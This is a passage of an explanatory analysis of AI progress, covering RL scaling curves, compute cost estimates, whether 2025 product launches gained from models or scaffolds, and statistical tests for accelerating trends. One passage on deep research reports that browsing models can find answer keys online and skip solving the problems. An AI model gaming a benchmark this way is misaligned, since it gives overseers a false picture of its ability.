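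R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_0 is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the model would approach with unlimited RL. C_mid is the compute needed to get halfway from R_0 to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Some changes to the training procedure raise the model's performance ceiling, while others only help the model reach it sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that R_0 is 20%, the ceiling A is 60%, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours. One change halves C_mid, and another raises A to 70%.

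| GPU-hours | Original | Faster approach | Higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.6% | 26.7% | 24.5% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 46.7% | 45.0% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 58.1% | 65.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% | 59.8% | 69.5% |

The faster method does better than the method with the higher ceiling in small trials, but worse in large ones. Its compute-equivalent gain is 2 at every scale. This measure doesn't work for the method with the higher ceiling, because no amount of compute would bring the original method to 65.5%.

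Khatri and colleagues found that letting the machines that write answers run continuously, instead of waiting for each update of the model, mostly saved compute. Changing the formula that turns rewards into updates raised the ceiling, as did allowing longer answers, though longer answers slowed early progress. One of the largest effects came from an engineering fix rather than a new paradigm. Computing the network's final layer at higher numerical precision removed small mismatches between the software that wrote the answers and the software that trained on them, which raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61.

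The distinction is less clear-cut than the formula suggests. When the researchers combined the best choices into one recipe and then reversed them one at a time, most versions ended near the same ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency. The precision fix made little difference in that test, though it did help a larger mixture-of-experts model. That model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute, so the choice of starting model mattered at least as much as the details of RL.

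The curves predicted later training, which is the important result for forecasting. The team fitted one to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of its longest run, and the model followed the curve up to 100,000. But that is only a doubling, and xAI's 200,000 GPUs could complete the whole run in about half an hour, ignoring differences between chips. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found extrapolation highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, with more variation in coding and planning. It adds that the plateau usually appears only very late, so a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits most affordable runs as well as a curve that levels off. A forecaster who sees no plateau in such a run can't rule one out within the next tenfold increase in compute.

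### Ord's million-to-one estimate

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tries to estimate the returns to compute at the frontier from two graphs OpenAI published when it launched o1. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raises the AIME score from about 33% to 66% in one graph, while the same increase in inference compute raises it from about 20% to 80% in the other. The RL line is about half as steep, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same improvement. A gain that takes 100 times the inference compute would take 10,000 times the RL compute.

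He then compares this with pretraining, using two earlier estimates, one from a study of board games, which imply that 1,000 times more inference compute is worth about as much as 100 times more training compute. Each generation of GPT models used roughly 100 times more training compute than the one before. Matching that gain through RL would therefore take 1,000^2, or a million, times the RL compute.

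Ord thinks RL training compute had already grown about a millionfold by November 2025, while at most doubling total training compute. Another millionfold increase from the level of Grok 4 would multiply the total by about a million, and he calculates that the training run would use five years of the world's electricity. He expected RL to grow at most another tenfold or hundredfold before further scaling required a large increase in total training compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the web version from a month earlier, he had allowed for only a tenfold increase.

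The cost argument is the same as Epoch AI's and is hard to dispute. The millionfold figure is much weaker. A literal reading of the o1 graph gives about 4,300 instead of 10,000. A later graph covering o1 and o3, on which the score rises from 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude, gives about 7,400. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that these slopes come from few data points and that better algorithms can change them. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the combined recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at far smaller scale. Doubling the slope in Ord's calculation would reduce the millionfold figure to a thousandfold.

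Ord also says that his result fits the small amount of information that RL extracts per operation, less than a ten-thousandth of what pretraining does. But if RL were less efficient by a constant factor, the curve would only shift to the right. For the curve to be flatter, RL has to become less efficient during training, which could happen because answers get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, a hundred times the compute allows only ten times the steps.

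Another problem with exchanging RL for inference at a fixed rate is that, as Epoch AI points out, RL lets models do some tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference. But Ord and Epoch AI agree that much of RL's benefit comes from letting models make productive use of longer outputs, which add to the cost of every use.

### Whether each task became more expensive

Ord estimates that RL added about 1% to the training costs of the first reasoning models, while their headline results took around 30 times as much inference. A company can spread training costs over all its users, but it pays for inference on every question. If models improved mainly because users paid for ever longer reasoning, the improvement should slow once an AI system costs as much as the person it replaces.

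Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that a rising cost per task doesn't by itself show that a gain came from inference scaling, which means using more compute on the same task. A programmer also charges more for a two-day job than for a two-hour one. The post therefore compares the AI system's cost with what a person would charge for the same task. If the ratio stays constant as tasks get bigger, the system is doing bigger jobs at the same relative cost. If the ratio rises, the gain comes from inference scaling and must eventually run out. Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 came from doing bigger jobs at the same relative cost, but the post illustrates the argument with invented data.

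*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…* (2026), a follow-up on Redwood's blog, used real runs from METR. For each model, it divided the inference cost of successful attempts at tasks close to the model's 50% time horizon by the human cost. The ratio was roughly 3% for current frontier models and showed no upward trend across successive models. When the analysis recalculated the time horizon with a limit on spending, the horizon doubled about every three months even at a limit of 1/32 of the human cost, almost as fast as with no limit.

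Ord had found moderate evidence that hourly costs were instead rising exponentially. Redwood's follow-up traces the difference to his method, which divides the budget a model needs to reach its full time horizon by that horizon. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29. Reaching a horizon in that range took a budget of more than $10 per task, because successes on much longer tasks also raise the estimated horizon, so Ord was in effect dividing the price of a four-hour task by 1.6 hours.

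This correction is convincing, but the 3% figure is probably too low. It counts only successes, and models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length. Including failures raised the ratio for o1 and o3, whose failed attempts were also expensive, though it still showed no upward trend. The costs are also estimates based on token counts and list prices, and the models ran in different software. The analysis measures money rather than computation, so if computation became cheaper, a constant ratio could hide an increase in operations per task. The analysis is good evidence that progress on METR's tasks didn't depend on increasingly unaffordable reasoning, but weaker evidence about how much compute contributed.

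The price of a given capability falls quickly. In Epoch AI's example, reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates the general trend at five- to tenfold per year, but warns that benchmarks may exaggerate it because small distilled models do disproportionately well on them.

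### Why GPT-5 could beat a larger model

OpenAI released two models in 2025 that seem to settle the argument against scale. GPT-4.5 had about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, and its training run was too big for one cluster. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, lists prices 15 times those of GPT-4o for input and 10 times for output. Customers didn't get a matching improvement. In the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-5 followed in August and did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, very likely with less training compute.

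Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the drop by comparing what an extra dollar could buy in pretraining and in post-training. Developers had been spending about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. The new reasoning techniques were worth roughly a tenfold increase in pretraining. If GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, developers could now get the same overall performance with $20 million and $2 million, which is 11% of the original total. Tripling the post-training budget would then add only $4 million.

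OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because post-training experiments are slower and more expensive on a larger model, and good training problems take time to collect. Anthropic was ahead in coding, and customers had been waiting for a GPT-5 since 2023. On Epoch's account, a smaller model was the quickest way to benefit from a new method while it was still cheap to scale.

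The comparison also covers only the final training runs. Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5. GPT-5 is good evidence that the new method is valuable, but not that progress no longer depends on compute.

GPT-4.5's reception does not show that pretraining had stopped working either. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates the effect of scale from eight Llama 3 models of different sizes, then predicts how much better than GPT-4 a model with ten times the compute should be. GPT-4.5 matched or beat that prediction. But it also benefited from about two years of improvements in data and algorithms, which should have lifted it above a prediction based only on scale. The returns to pretraining may therefore have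 weakened somewhat. OpenAI's pretraining loss data from 2026, discussed below, are more direct evidence.

Pretraining also affects what RL can achieve. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same RL to versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. The versions with more pretraining improved faster during RL and reached higher final performance. Without extensive reasoning training, GPT-4.5 may therefore have shown only part of the benefit of its pretraining.

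### Two checks for any new method

A forecaster can first ask whether a new method still beats the old one when both get the same total compute, including the compute used to run them. Shen and colleagues ran this comparison for RL in chess. They pretrained small models on human games, fine-tuned them on lines of possible play, and applied RL to puzzles. For each total budget, they stopped pretraining at different points and used the remaining compute for RL. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. A formula fitted to their runs puts the best share at about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter model.

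In this setting, RL was a better use of compute than further pretraining for accuracy at the first attempt, but further pretraining was often better when a model got 16 attempts per puzzle. These runs were about a million times smaller than frontier runs, so the exact shares may not carry over to large language models.

If performance rises by a for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute and by b for each tenfold increase in RL compute, the best share of compute for RL is b/(a + b) at every budget. Ord's figures make b a third of a, so the best share is 25%, which is within the range found in chess. Even returns as low as he estimates would therefore justify using a quarter of the training compute for RL, which would then supply a quarter of the gain from each tenfold increase in the total.

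The other check is to count how many more tenfold increases in compute someone can afford. When RL used 1% as much compute as pretraining, it could grow tenfold twice before it matched pretraining, and the two increases together only doubled the cost of the run. The next tenfold increase takes more than a year at the usual growth in compute, even with pretraining held fixed. If an AI system costs 3% as much as a person, its inference compute can increase tenfold about one and a half times before it costs the same as the person.

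## Separating the model from the product in the research releases of 2025

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released products that browse the web, write software or look for scientific ideas with little supervision. Each launch came with striking results, but there were fewer breakthroughs than launches, because several of the products applied the same advance in reasoning training to different tasks and others put an existing model inside better software.

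A research product gives users access to a laboratory's recent research result. Companies often call these products research previews. In OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the label means that the product has limitations and will change in response to feedback. It doesn't indicate how new the research behind the product is.

### Three questions to ask of a launch

The software around a model, which gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, is called a scaffold. For any launch, a forecaster can ask:

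1. Did the developer train the model in a new way?
2. Did it build a new scaffold or add tools?
3. Does the gain survive when somebody swaps the model and keeps the scaffold?

If an older model does nearly as well in the new scaffold, most of the gain came from the scaffold. The source of the gain is often less clear, because a scaffold may help only a model that is good enough to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company tests every combination of two models and two scaffolds.

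| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 25% |
| New model | 40% | 60% |

The launch announcement will probably compare the new model in the new scaffold, which scores 60%, with the old model in the old scaffold, which scores 20%. Changing only the model raises the score by 20 points, to 40%, and changing only the scaffold raises it by 5, to 25%. The other 15 points of the gain appear only when the two are combined. The Shapley method splits those 15 points equally, crediting the model with 27.5 points in total and the scaffold with 12.5. Announcements usually omit the 40% and 25% scores, so outsiders can't do this calculation.

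### Operator and the choice of baseline

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 to American subscribers on its Pro plan. Operator uses its own browser to carry out tasks such as filling in forms and ordering groceries. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model behind it, which combines GPT-4o's vision with reasoning developed through RL. The model receives a screenshot, reasons about the next step, and clicks, types or scrolls with a virtual mouse and keyboard. It repeats this with a new screenshot until it finishes the task or needs the user's help.

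On OSWorld, a test of controlling a whole computer, the model completed 38.1% of tasks, compared with 22.0% for the previous best system and 72.4% for people. On WebArena, which uses imitation websites, it scored 58.1%, while earlier systems that worked through a screen, mouse and keyboard reached 36.2%. But the best agent built specifically for web browsing had already reached 57.1%, and on WebVoyager, which uses live websites, the model tied with web-browsing agents at 87%. OpenAI's advance was a single interface that performed about as well as those agents on the web and also worked outside a browser.

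Small changes in instructions could matter as much as these differences between systems. When OpenAI asked Operator to find a London concert hall, it succeeded in eight of ten attempts with exact hours and a hint about the site's search filters, but in only three of ten with vaguer instructions. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, but the results show why a product's score can't be read as its model's score.

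The product idea wasn't new either. In *Introducing Operator*, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that Operator's interface was very similar to a computer-use demonstration Anthropic had released the previous October. In July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent and announced that the separate site would close.

### How OpenAI trained deep research

Deep research, which OpenAI launched on 2 February 2025, spends 5 to 30 minutes searching the web and then writes a report with citations. It runs on an early version of o3. According to the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), OpenAI built new sets of browsing tasks and used RL to train the model to search, click, scroll, read files and run calculations in Python.

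Some tasks had a known answer. Others were open-ended and came with a rubric, a list of what a good response should contain. A reasoning model graded each response against the answer or the rubric. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) calls the training "end-to-end", meaning it covered the whole sequence of searches and decisions rather than each step separately. If the model abandons an unhelpful page, tries another search and then gets a good grade, training makes that whole sequence more likely, so nobody has to write a rule for when to abandon a page.

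OpenAI says it used the same RL methods as for o1. The tasks and tools were new, and OpenAI also used rubrics to extend RL to questions without a single checkable answer. This relied on the kind of model-based judge that DeepSeek had avoided when it trained R1 to reason. OpenAI doesn't report how much of the improvement came from rubric-graded tasks, so it is hard to tell how important they were.

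The main result was a score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects. OpenAI compared the score with those of models without browsing.

| Model | Score | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.3% | None |
| o1 | 9.1% | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.4% (text questions only) | None |
| o3-mini (high) | 13.0% (text questions only) | None |
| Deep research | 26.6% | Browsing and Python |

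Deep research scored nearly three times as high as o1, but it had a newer underlying model, additional training and access to the web. The announcement gives no score for the same model without browsing, so it doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

GAIA, a set of practical questions that require browsing and other tools, is a fairer comparison because the earlier systems on its leaderboard presumably had tools too. Deep research averaged 67.4% in a single attempt, against 63.6% for the previous best. Its score rose to 72.6% when OpenAI combined the answers from 64 attempts. The single-attempt lead was less than four points, so much of the lead on Humanity's Last Exam may have come from comparing a system that could look things up with models that couldn't.

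Browsing also makes benchmark scores less reliable, because a model can find an answer key or part of a solution online instead of solving the problem. OpenAI raises this concern about its safety evaluations in the system card, and says that removing the questions from the training data is no longer enough. The same could happen with any test whose questions are public.

Models now do much better on Humanity's Last Exam. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The record set by deep research was little more than a third of that. The exam's makers have also released a refined version with 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in October 2026.

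OpenAI still offers deep research, although its record has been beaten. In April 2025 OpenAI added a cheaper option that runs on a version of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, and said that it kept quality high. This is the kind of model swap that the third question is about, but OpenAI gave no scores for it in the announcement. In February 2026 OpenAI let users connect deep research to other apps and restrict its searches to sites they trust.

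ChatGPT agent, launched on 17 July 2025, combined Operator and deep research. Operator's ability to act on websites became a mode in ChatGPT, and deep research could use a visual browser when users chose that mode. OpenAI's notes on the change describe what users can do and give no scores. Combining the tools probably made both more useful, but much of the ability had come from training the earlier products, so a forecaster shouldn't count it again.

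### AlphaEvolve's loop of proposing, testing and selecting

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), published on 14 May, introduced a system for designing algorithms. The system uses existing Gemini models to search for better computer programs, and the search doesn't change the models' parameters. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and a scoring program determining which survive.

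*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes the loop in detail. The user writes a function that scores any proposed solution, supplies a first program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that the system may change. The system picks one program to modify and several others as inspiration from a database of earlier attempts, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A Gemini model then proposes edits, either the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash, which supplies many quick suggestions, or Gemini 2.0 Pro, which supplies fewer but better ones.

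The system runs the edited program, scores it and adds it to the database. It can start with easy tests, so that bad programs fail before they use much compute. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the highest scorers, because an unusual program with a mediocre score may lead to a better one. Evaluating one program can take around 100 hours of compute, which the system can spread over many machines.

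For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve looks for programs that are good at searching for solutions. Each candidate program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution found so far. Programs that make large gains from a random start tend to do best early on, and programs that make fine adjustments do best later. The final solution may therefore come from a series of different search methods.

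An earlier DeepMind system, FunSearch, also combined a language model with evolutionary search. It changed a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines, needed millions of samples from the model, and didn't benefit from larger models. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples, and does better with stronger models. On this account, the new scaffold let this kind of search benefit from progress in language models.

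### What the ablations and open copies show

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time and ran it on matrix multiplication. One version, without evolution, started from the same initial program every time instead of building on earlier attempts. Others left out background information about the problem, stopped the system from improving its own prompts, allowed it to change only one function, or used only a small language model. Every version did worse than the full system. On a second problem, sphere packing, they tested only the removal of evolution and the removal of background information, and each made the results worse.

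These results are good evidence that both the scaffold and the model contributed, but weaker evidence of how much each contributed, because the group ran each version only three times per target and published the results as curves that combine several targets. The small-model version is the closest to a model swap, and it did worse, so at least part of the gain depended on a strong model.

Developers outside Google have since rebuilt the loop. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, and reports a good balance of quality and cost with open-weight models. So a good part of the gain doesn't seem to require Google's models or private software. But the comparison used AlphaEvolve's published results rather than new runs with the same compute. CodeEvolve also beat two other open versions of the loop on six of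 nine problems under matched budgets, which suggests the details of the scaffold matter too.

The loop also depends on people who know how to state the problem. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which the original paper reports discoveries, and advised on how to set them up. Comparing AlphaEvolve's results with earlier records does not account for this human work.

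### From matrix multiplication to Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4 × 4 case. AlphaEvolve's method works for complex numbers, and therefore for real numbers too.

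Saving one multiplication matters because the method can be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. A 64 × 64 matrix can be divided into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, and each block can be divided the same way twice more. The new method then needs (48/49)^3, or about 94%, of the multiplications that Strassen's needs. For very large matrices, the number of multiplications grows as the matrix width to the power 2.792 instead of 2.807. These figures count only multiplications, so they don't mean that computers will multiply matrices 6% faster.

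AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 sizes of matrix multiplication. For example, it reduced the number of scalar multiplications needed to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 6 matrix from 93 to 90. For 3 × 3 matrices, it only matched the record of 23. On a separate set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. In 11 dimensions, it found an arrangement in which 593 spheres touch a central one, where the record had been 592.

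Google also used AlphaEvolve to make its own computing more efficient. AlphaEvolve found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's data centres. It also found a better way to divide up matrix multiplications, which made one important piece of training software 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These two figures imply that the software had taken up roughly 5% of training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up one implementation of attention by 32%.

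A 1% cut in training time is a compute multiplier of about 1.01. It would take about 18 such gains to reach 1.2, the size that Amodei considers common. But Novikov and colleagues report that the work took days of engineering instead of months, so the larger benefit may be that engineers can make many more small improvements.

By 2026 the system had become a regular tool. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that Google uses the system to design its next AI chips and that the system reduced the extra data written by Spanner, Google's database system, by 20%. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These are selected successes, and the page doesn't report how many attempts failed. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for Google Cloud customers in December 2025, and Google made AlphaEvolve generally available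 in July 2026.

### The AI co-scientist and the difficulty of judging ideas

AlphaEvolve works only where a program can score solutions. Google's AI co-scientist uses a similar process on scientific hypotheses, which are much harder to score. *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025), which introduced the system on 19 February, describes a scaffold built on Gemini 2.0 and reports no new model training.

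A scientist enters a research goal in ordinary language. A supervising agent assigns work to six kinds of specialised agents, which propose, criticise, rank and improve hypotheses, compare them for similarity, and review the whole process. The hypotheses compete in a tournament scored with the Elo system used to rate chess players. The best ideas go through further rounds of debate and revision.

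On 15 research goals chosen by experts, the ratings rose as the system used more compute and overtook the ratings of other models and of the experts' own best guesses. But the system rates ideas through its own tournament, so higher ratings may not mean better ideas. Gottweis and Natarajan offer two checks. Higher-rated answers to difficult science questions were more likely to be right, and in a comparison covering 11 of the research goals, human experts preferred the system's ideas to those of other models. Both results are encouraging, though 11 goals is a small sample.

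Laboratory experiments are better evidence. The co-scientist suggested existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, and some slowed the growth of cancer cells in the laboratory. It also proposed targets for treating liver fibrosis, and these showed promise in small tissue cultures grown from human cells. In a third test, its explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread among bacterial species matched a discovery that researchers at Imperial College London had already made but not published. Experts guided the system in all three projects, and the published literature may have contained useful clues to the bacterial result.

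Google first offered the co-scientist to research organisations through a trusted-tester programme. Google Cloud's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with AI* (2026) lists the Stanford liver study, published in December 2025, and a paper on the system, published in *Nature* in May 2026. None of these results shows how much the tournament adds, because that would require laboratory tests of ideas the same Gemini model produced without the tournament.

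### Claude Code, Codex and the evidence on scaffolds

Coding agents allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can run the same model in different scaffolds. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a research preview of Claude Code, and customers could also use the model without Claude Code. OpenAI followed in May with a research preview of Codex, which ran on a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained further with RL on programming tasks. Both products can read a project's files, change code and run tests with little supervision.

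METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether these two scaffolds let a model complete longer tasks. METR's simplest scaffold, ReAct, lets a model take an action, see the result and repeat. Another METR scaffold, Triframe, has one copy of the model suggest a strategy, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals, then carries out the best one. Codex is a simple loop with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code is also a loop, but its main agent can start other agents to search the code or make plans. Both products use long prompts written for their own company's models.

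METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. It then recalculated each time horizon many times from random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, close to the 50% expected if the two performed equally well. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Earlier, smaller tests with other models had also found no major improvement.

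To test whether the products needed a larger token budget, METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, and the time horizon barely changed. METR also found some habits that suit interactive use better than an automated test. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed a plan to the end and submitted a poor solution instead of starting again.

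Scaffolds may still be important despite this result. METR compared commercial scaffolds with competent basic ones, and all of them let the model act and see the results. It also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a version made for coding that might use Codex better. The METR researcher doubts that switching models would more than double the time horizon, but even a smaller gain would matter. Some users disagree with the finding, and one comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* describes a general consensus that GPT models do better in Codex than in other scaffolds.

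Both could be right, because most users help the agent as it works. They notice mistakes, answer questions and ask for changes, and a good product makes this easier. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. A scaffold that helps a person correct such fixes could be valuable even if it doesn't raise the score the model gets without human help.

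The rise of Claude Code also suggests that the model mattered more than the scaffold. Interconnects' *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026) attributes much of the excitement about coding agents in early 2026 to a sudden, large improvement when Claude Code began to run on Opus 4.5. By then, the product had been available for most of a year. This is weaker evidence than METR's experiment, because Anthropic kept improving Claude Code during that time.

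Both products have since moved beyond programming. Towards AI's *Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3 Ship Minutes Apart* describes how OpenAI began to promote Codex for slide decks and data analysis, and how Anthropic developed Claude Code into Cowork, a product for people who don't write software.

AlphaEvolve's scaffold seems to matter much more than the coding agents' scaffolds do, probably because it gives the model the scores from thousands of earlier attempts, which the model would otherwise lack. Claude Code and ReAct give a model much the same information as each other, so arranging the loop better adds less.

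### Sorting the launches

In the table, a launch counts as a new method if it introduced a way to train a model or use compute that changes what further compute or better models can achieve.

| Launch in 2025 | What the company trained | What it assembled | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (January) | GPT-4o's vision combined with RL for using screens | Browser, screenshots, virtual mouse and keyboard | New application of reasoning training |
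| Deep research (February) | Early o3, with RL on browsing tasks | Web browser, Python, file reading | New application of reasoning training |
| AI co-scientist (February) | Nothing new reported | Six kinds of agents, a supervisor and a tournament | Product engineering |
| Claude Code (February) | No separate model | Coding tools, planning and additional agents | Product engineering |
| AlphaEvolve (May) | Nothing new reported | Evolutionary search with automatic scoring | New method |
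| Codex (May) | A version of o3, with RL on programming tasks | Coding tools and a place to run code | New application of reasoning training |
| ChatGPT agent (July) | No separate training described in OpenAI's update notes | Operator and deep research in one product | Product engineering |

AlphaEvolve's entry is the most disputable. It could count as an optimisation of FunSearch, which used the same basic idea. It is listed as a new method because it benefits from larger models and FunSearch did not, so progress in models can now improve the results of this kind of search. But this applies only to problems whose solutions can be scored automatically, and the models themselves didn't become more capable.

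The co-scientist could move into the same class if tests against real experiments showed that longer tournaments produce better hypotheses. So far, the evidence that more compute helps comes mainly from the system's own ratings. Deep research could also count as a new method if grading with rubrics proved to be the main reason it worked, because that would make RL useful for many tasks without checkable answers. ChatGPT agent would count as another application of reasoning training if much of its ability came from training a model to switch between the combined tools. The classification of Claude Code is less likely to change, though the line between model and product blurs as companies design the two together.

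## Explaining a change in the speed of progress

Most of the estimates so far are averages over several years, so forecasts that extend them will be wrong when progress changes speed. In the two most important recent cases, scores on several capability measures began to rise faster in 2024, and the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in early 2026. A forecaster has to establish that each trend really changed before asking why.

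### Testing whether a trend has bent

Suppose the best model's score on an index, recorded every six months, is 100, 104, 108, 112, 116, 123.5 and 131. The score seems to rise by 8 points a year up to the fifth record and by 15 a year afterwards. A single straight line fitted to all seven scores rises by 10 points a year and misses two of them by 2.5 points. Two lines that meet at the fifth score fit perfectly.

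Real scores are noisy, though, and two lines always fit at least as well as one, because the analyst gets to choose a second slope and the date of the break. In *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong discussion of METR's time horizons, one commenter points out that you could use the extra freedom just to fit the last model exactly. Statisticians therefore penalise extra parameters. A common way to do it is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where a lower value is better:

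BIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + k · ln(n)

Here n is the number of scores, RSS is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of parameters. With seven scores, a second slope and a break date add 2 · ln 7, or about 3.9, so two lines are preferred to one only if they cut the squared error by at least 43%.

Predicting scores the analyst hasn't used is a harder test. For the next record in the example, the single line predicts 133.5 and the two lines predict 138.5. If the next model scores 138, the bend was probably real, since nobody could have picked the break date to suit a score that didn't exist yet.

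Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this second test to four measures of capability. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early part of each record, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It measured how badly each curve predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. It also dropped observations to see whether the ranking of the curves changed. It prepared the data in four ways. One of these interpolates between record-setting models, because otherwise a company that releases models more often can appear to be progressing faster.

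### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI had already found that the best score on its capabilities index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year until around April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. In the 2026 tests, three of the four measures also showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

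Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well. Forecasters therefore can't tell from the data whether progress moved to a new steady pace in 2024 or has been speeding up since then, although the two possibilities lead to very different forecasts for 2028.

The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. A single straight line predicted its results best. Companies haven't focused their RL on this kind of task, which may explain why progress on it didn't speed up. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could easily have gone unnoticed.

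METR's own estimates also shifted toward faster progress. It originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, and mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024 based on only six models. *METR Time Horizons* describes the later update, in which the horizon doubled about every 3.5 months for models released from 2024 on. At that rate, the horizon grows roughly tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold under the original estimate.

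*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with realistic uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The check couldn't test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would bias the results.

A more serious problem is that equal steps in the horizon aren't equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI depends on the time a person needs to do it. Difficulty barely increases between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR originally measured a horizon of about five minutes for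 GPT-4 and about forty for o1, so the leading models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024. This may explain some of the apparent acceleration, but it can't explain why the horizon kept growing quickly in 2025, when the best models had left that range.

 The evidence for a break in 2024 is good for tasks with checkable answers and thin for everything else.

### Why reasoning models don't settle the cause

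The arrival of reasoning models is the obvious explanation for the change. The estimated date of the break, April 2024, is five months before OpenAI released o1, but such estimates can easily be off by some months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, is another candidate. It was unusually good at programming without writing long chains of thought, and a participant in the LessWrong discussion suspects that Anthropic had already trained it with RL on checkable tasks. If so, the training method mattered before visible reasoning did.

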